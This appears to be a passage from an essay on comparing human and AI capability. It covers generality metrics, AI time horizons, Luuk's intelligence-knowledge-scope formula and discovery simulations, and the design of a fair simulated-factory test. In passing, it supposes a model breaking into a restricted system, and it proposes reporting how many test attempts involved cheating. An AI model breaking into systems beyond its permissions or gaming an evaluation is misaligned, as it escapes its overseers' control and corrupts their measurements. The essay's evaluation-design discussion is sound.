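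Clear wins are rarer when the tasks have little in common. Suppose two agents are equally likely to win each of ten unrelated tasks, with no ties. The chance that one agent wins all ten is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. If the better agent has a 90 per cent chance of winning each task, it wins all ten about 35 per cent of the time. A strong general factor makes clear wins more likely, so we can expect many between an old language model and a new one, but few between an octopus and a human.

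The objection would also rule out comparisons we make all the time. A nurse and a pilot work in different contexts, but we can still give both a new card game and see who learns it faster. From the result we could compare how well they learn card games, and perhaps something more general, but not how well they would fly a plane.

### Separating capability from generality

A general factor is a property of a group, so it doesn't measure how general any one agent is. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose measures that apply to a single person, animal or AI system. They plot the agent's success against task difficulty. Capability is how much difficulty the agent can handle overall, and generality is how evenly it succeeds at all kinds of task up to that level.

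A simplified example uses two kinds of task, one with words and one with shapes, each with ten levels of difficulty. Ana can do every word task up to level 6 and every shape task up to level 4. A computer program can do every word task but no shape tasks.

| Difficulty | Ana's success | Program's success |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Levels 7 to 10 | 0% | 50% |

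Adding up the success rates gives a capability of 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5 for Ana and 10 × 0.5 = 5 for the program. These are also their average limits, (6 + 4)/2 and (10 + 0)/2. Ana's limits are each 1 level from her average, and the program's are each 5 levels from its average. If we define generality as one divided by this distance, Ana scores 1 and the program scores 0.2, so she is much more general even though they are equally capable.

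When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to people, other animals and AI systems, they found that very specialised agents can be highly capable and that general agents can have little capability. But among groups with high capability, they rarely found that further gains in capability came with smaller gains in generality.

Success rates alone can't always distinguish a specialist from an unreliable agent. An agent that solved each word or shape task half the time would have the same results as the program in the table. To tell them apart, we would have to repeat the tasks and see whether each agent kept failing the same ones.

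A time horizon measures capability in this sense, using the time humans take on a task as a proxy for its difficulty. Two models could have the same 50 per cent horizon of eight hours but different 80 per cent horizons, one of four hours and the other of half an hour. The first would be much more dependable on shorter jobs, which the 50 per cent horizon alone would not show.

Measuring difficulty in minutes instead of levels can also change who is rated more capable. Suppose a task at level 1 takes an expert 2 minutes, and each further level doubles the time. Ben can do word tasks up to level 8 but shape tasks only up to level 1, so his average limit is 4.5, below Ana's 5. In minutes, though, Ben's limits are 256 and 2, with an average of 129, while Ana's are 64 and 16, with an average of 40.

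Neither scale matches difficulty for AI systems across its whole range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, it rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If different tasks are hard for people and for machines, as on some of the adapted psychological tests, no single scale of difficulty will suit both.

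### Intelligence, knowledge and scope of action

An agent's results also depend on what it knows and what it is allowed to do. Hendrik Luuk tries to separate these in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He compares the intelligence of two systems only when they have access to the same knowledge and the same computing budget. Each system proposes a ranked list of hypotheses, which an experiment then accepts or rejects. Its score is

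score = total weight of accepted hypotheses / total weight of all hypotheses

Hypotheses higher on the list have at least as much weight as those below them. Suppose the weights for three hypotheses are 3, 2 and 1. A system whose first and third hypotheses are right scores 4/6, or 0.67. One whose second and third are right scores 3/6, or 0.5. The system with the higher average score across many problems is the more intelligent one.

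This definition covers one part of intelligence, deciding what is worth testing. Luuk's competence circuit, IKC + KC + C, combines intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and scope of action (C), each measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

C appears in all three terms, K in two and I in only one, so the formula makes scope of action (C) the most important variable before anyone has collected data. The table starts with I, K and C all at 1 and shows how the result changes when we halve one of them. The last column uses a version of the formula that gives the intelligence term ten times the weight.

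| Change | Fall in IKC + KC + C | Fall in 10IKC + KC + C |
|---|---|---|
| Halve intelligence | 17% | 42% |
| Halve knowledge | 33% | 46% |
| Halve scope of action | 50% | 50% |

Halving intelligence matters only a third as much as halving scope of action in Luuk's version of the formula, and nearly as much in the other version. Luuk chose the simplest formula that met his requirements and calls it an "accounting device", not a calibrated law. It helps keep track of what might explain a result, but it can't show that scope of action matters more than intelligence, because that depends on weights nobody has measured.

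The three quantities can also affect one another. A model that breaks into a restricted system has used its intelligence to enlarge its scope of action. If we measure its scope only after the break-in, we will wrongly attribute the effect of its intelligence to C.

Luuk also calculates how much faster a more intelligent agent would make discoveries. His agents choose hypotheses to test from a pool in which only a fraction r would be productive. An agent with a selection bias of β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive one is

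p = β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose 10 per cent of the options are productive, and one agent has a bias of 0.9 and another has a bias of 0.1. The first agent's chance of picking a productive option on each test is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the second's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. On average, the first needs 1.1 tests to find a productive option and the second needs 5.3, so the speed-up is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8.

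| Productive options | Chance with a bias of 0.9 | Chance with a bias of 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |

Intelligence makes little difference when nearly every option works. The difference grows as good options become rarer, but the speed-up never exceeds 0.9/0.1 = 9, because the weaker agent is assumed to find the best option one time in ten, even among millions of bad ones. If that agent had no bias and chose at random, the speed-up would be about 9 when 10 per cent of the options were productive and about 90 when 1 per cent were, and it would keep growing without limit as they became rarer. Nobody has measured the bias β for people or real AI systems, so the limit of 9 isn't an estimate of how much faster than people machines could be.

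Luuk tested the idea in simulations with 100 possible discoveries, some of which became available only after others. He ran each of six scenarios 100 times. The table shows the average time that agents with the same two biases took to finish.

| Scenario | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless options added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Quick digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
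| Quick digital tests, with delays for permission | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Slow physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

A permission delay shrinks the better agent's advantage because good choices can't save the time spent waiting. The delay added about 56 units of time to the weaker agent's total, an increase of about 60 per cent, and 41 to the better agent's, which became nearly five times as long. If a person and a model both have to wait a week for a manager's signature, their results may look alike even though one planned much better.

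With the slow tests, both agents take about a hundred times longer, but the advantage is almost unchanged as a ratio. Luuk fixes the time per test, so a clever agent can't save time by inventing a better experiment. All the agents eventually make about the same number of discoveries, and intelligence affects only how soon they make them. The simulation therefore leaves out the possibility that one agent could think of something another never would.

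### Brains and technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define broadly as the ability to change one's environment. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but couldn't fly, cure infections or alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the difference comes from knowledge and technology, not biology. If so, a fair comparison for an AI system is a person with modern tools, which can include AI.

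One reply is that people had to invent the technology. If our brains are the same as our ancestors', they can't explain why we have more power, but they may still contribute a lot to it. A chimpanzee with a well-equipped workshop still won't build a radio. If an AI system were better than people at inventing tools, giving both the same tools today wouldn't keep them equal for long.

Technology explains much of the difference in power between agents with similar minds, but an agent's mind also affects what technology it can use and invent. Comparisons should therefore include tests in which agents have the same tools and tests in which they have to make their own. Inventing a tool may require slow experiments and help from other people, so a short test will miss some of the difference between agents.

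### A better comparison

To compare Ines with an AI system at running a simulated factory, researchers should first give both resources and scope of action that match as closely as possible. Both get the same budget, information, permitted orders and monthly limit on orders. Both can keep notes, but neither can run code or see the files that calculate the score.

Researchers also have to decide how to match the cost of the agents. ARC Prize's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, the cost of the run would have covered nearly 1,500 human attempts. If we count only the energy a person's brain uses, priced as electricity, the human cost falls to about 0.067 cents per attempt. As with optimization power, an agent's efficiency depends on which resource we count, so researchers should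 report money, time and energy separately.

Ines had a childhood and the AI system didn't, so their past experience can't be made equal. Novel tasks reduce the advantage of past training, which fits Chollet's emphasis on learning over skill. The researchers could generate factories with invented machines and rules, keep them private, and ask Ines whether she has run anything similar. Good options should be rare enough that random choices usually fail, or the test won't separate strong planners from weak ones.

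Next, the researchers change one thing at a time for both agents. Here are some invented results, averaged over many factories.

| Condition | Ines's months on target | AI system's months on target |
|---|---|---|
| Matched conditions | 7 | 7 |
| No notes | 6 | 2 |
| Able to run code | 8 | 11 |
| Double the budget | 9 | 8 |
| Rules change after six months | 6 | 4 |

Judged only under matched conditions, the AI system and Ines would seem equally good. The other rows show that the AI system depends more on notes and benefits more from running code, while Ines makes better use of extra money and copes better when the rules change. The researchers could also test changes in combination, because running code might help the AI system only if it can keep notes.

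Comparisons of machines and humans should report the full results, including the range in each condition, how many attempts involved cheating, and how success falls as the factories become harder. METR already uses several kinds of task for some evaluations. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a restricted version of an AI research competition and a test of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026).

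A factory owner could use such a profile without deciding who is more intelligent. If she can let outside software run code on her computers and rarely changes her machines, the AI system would be the better choice. If she can't allow that and replaces her machines every few months, she should hire Ines.
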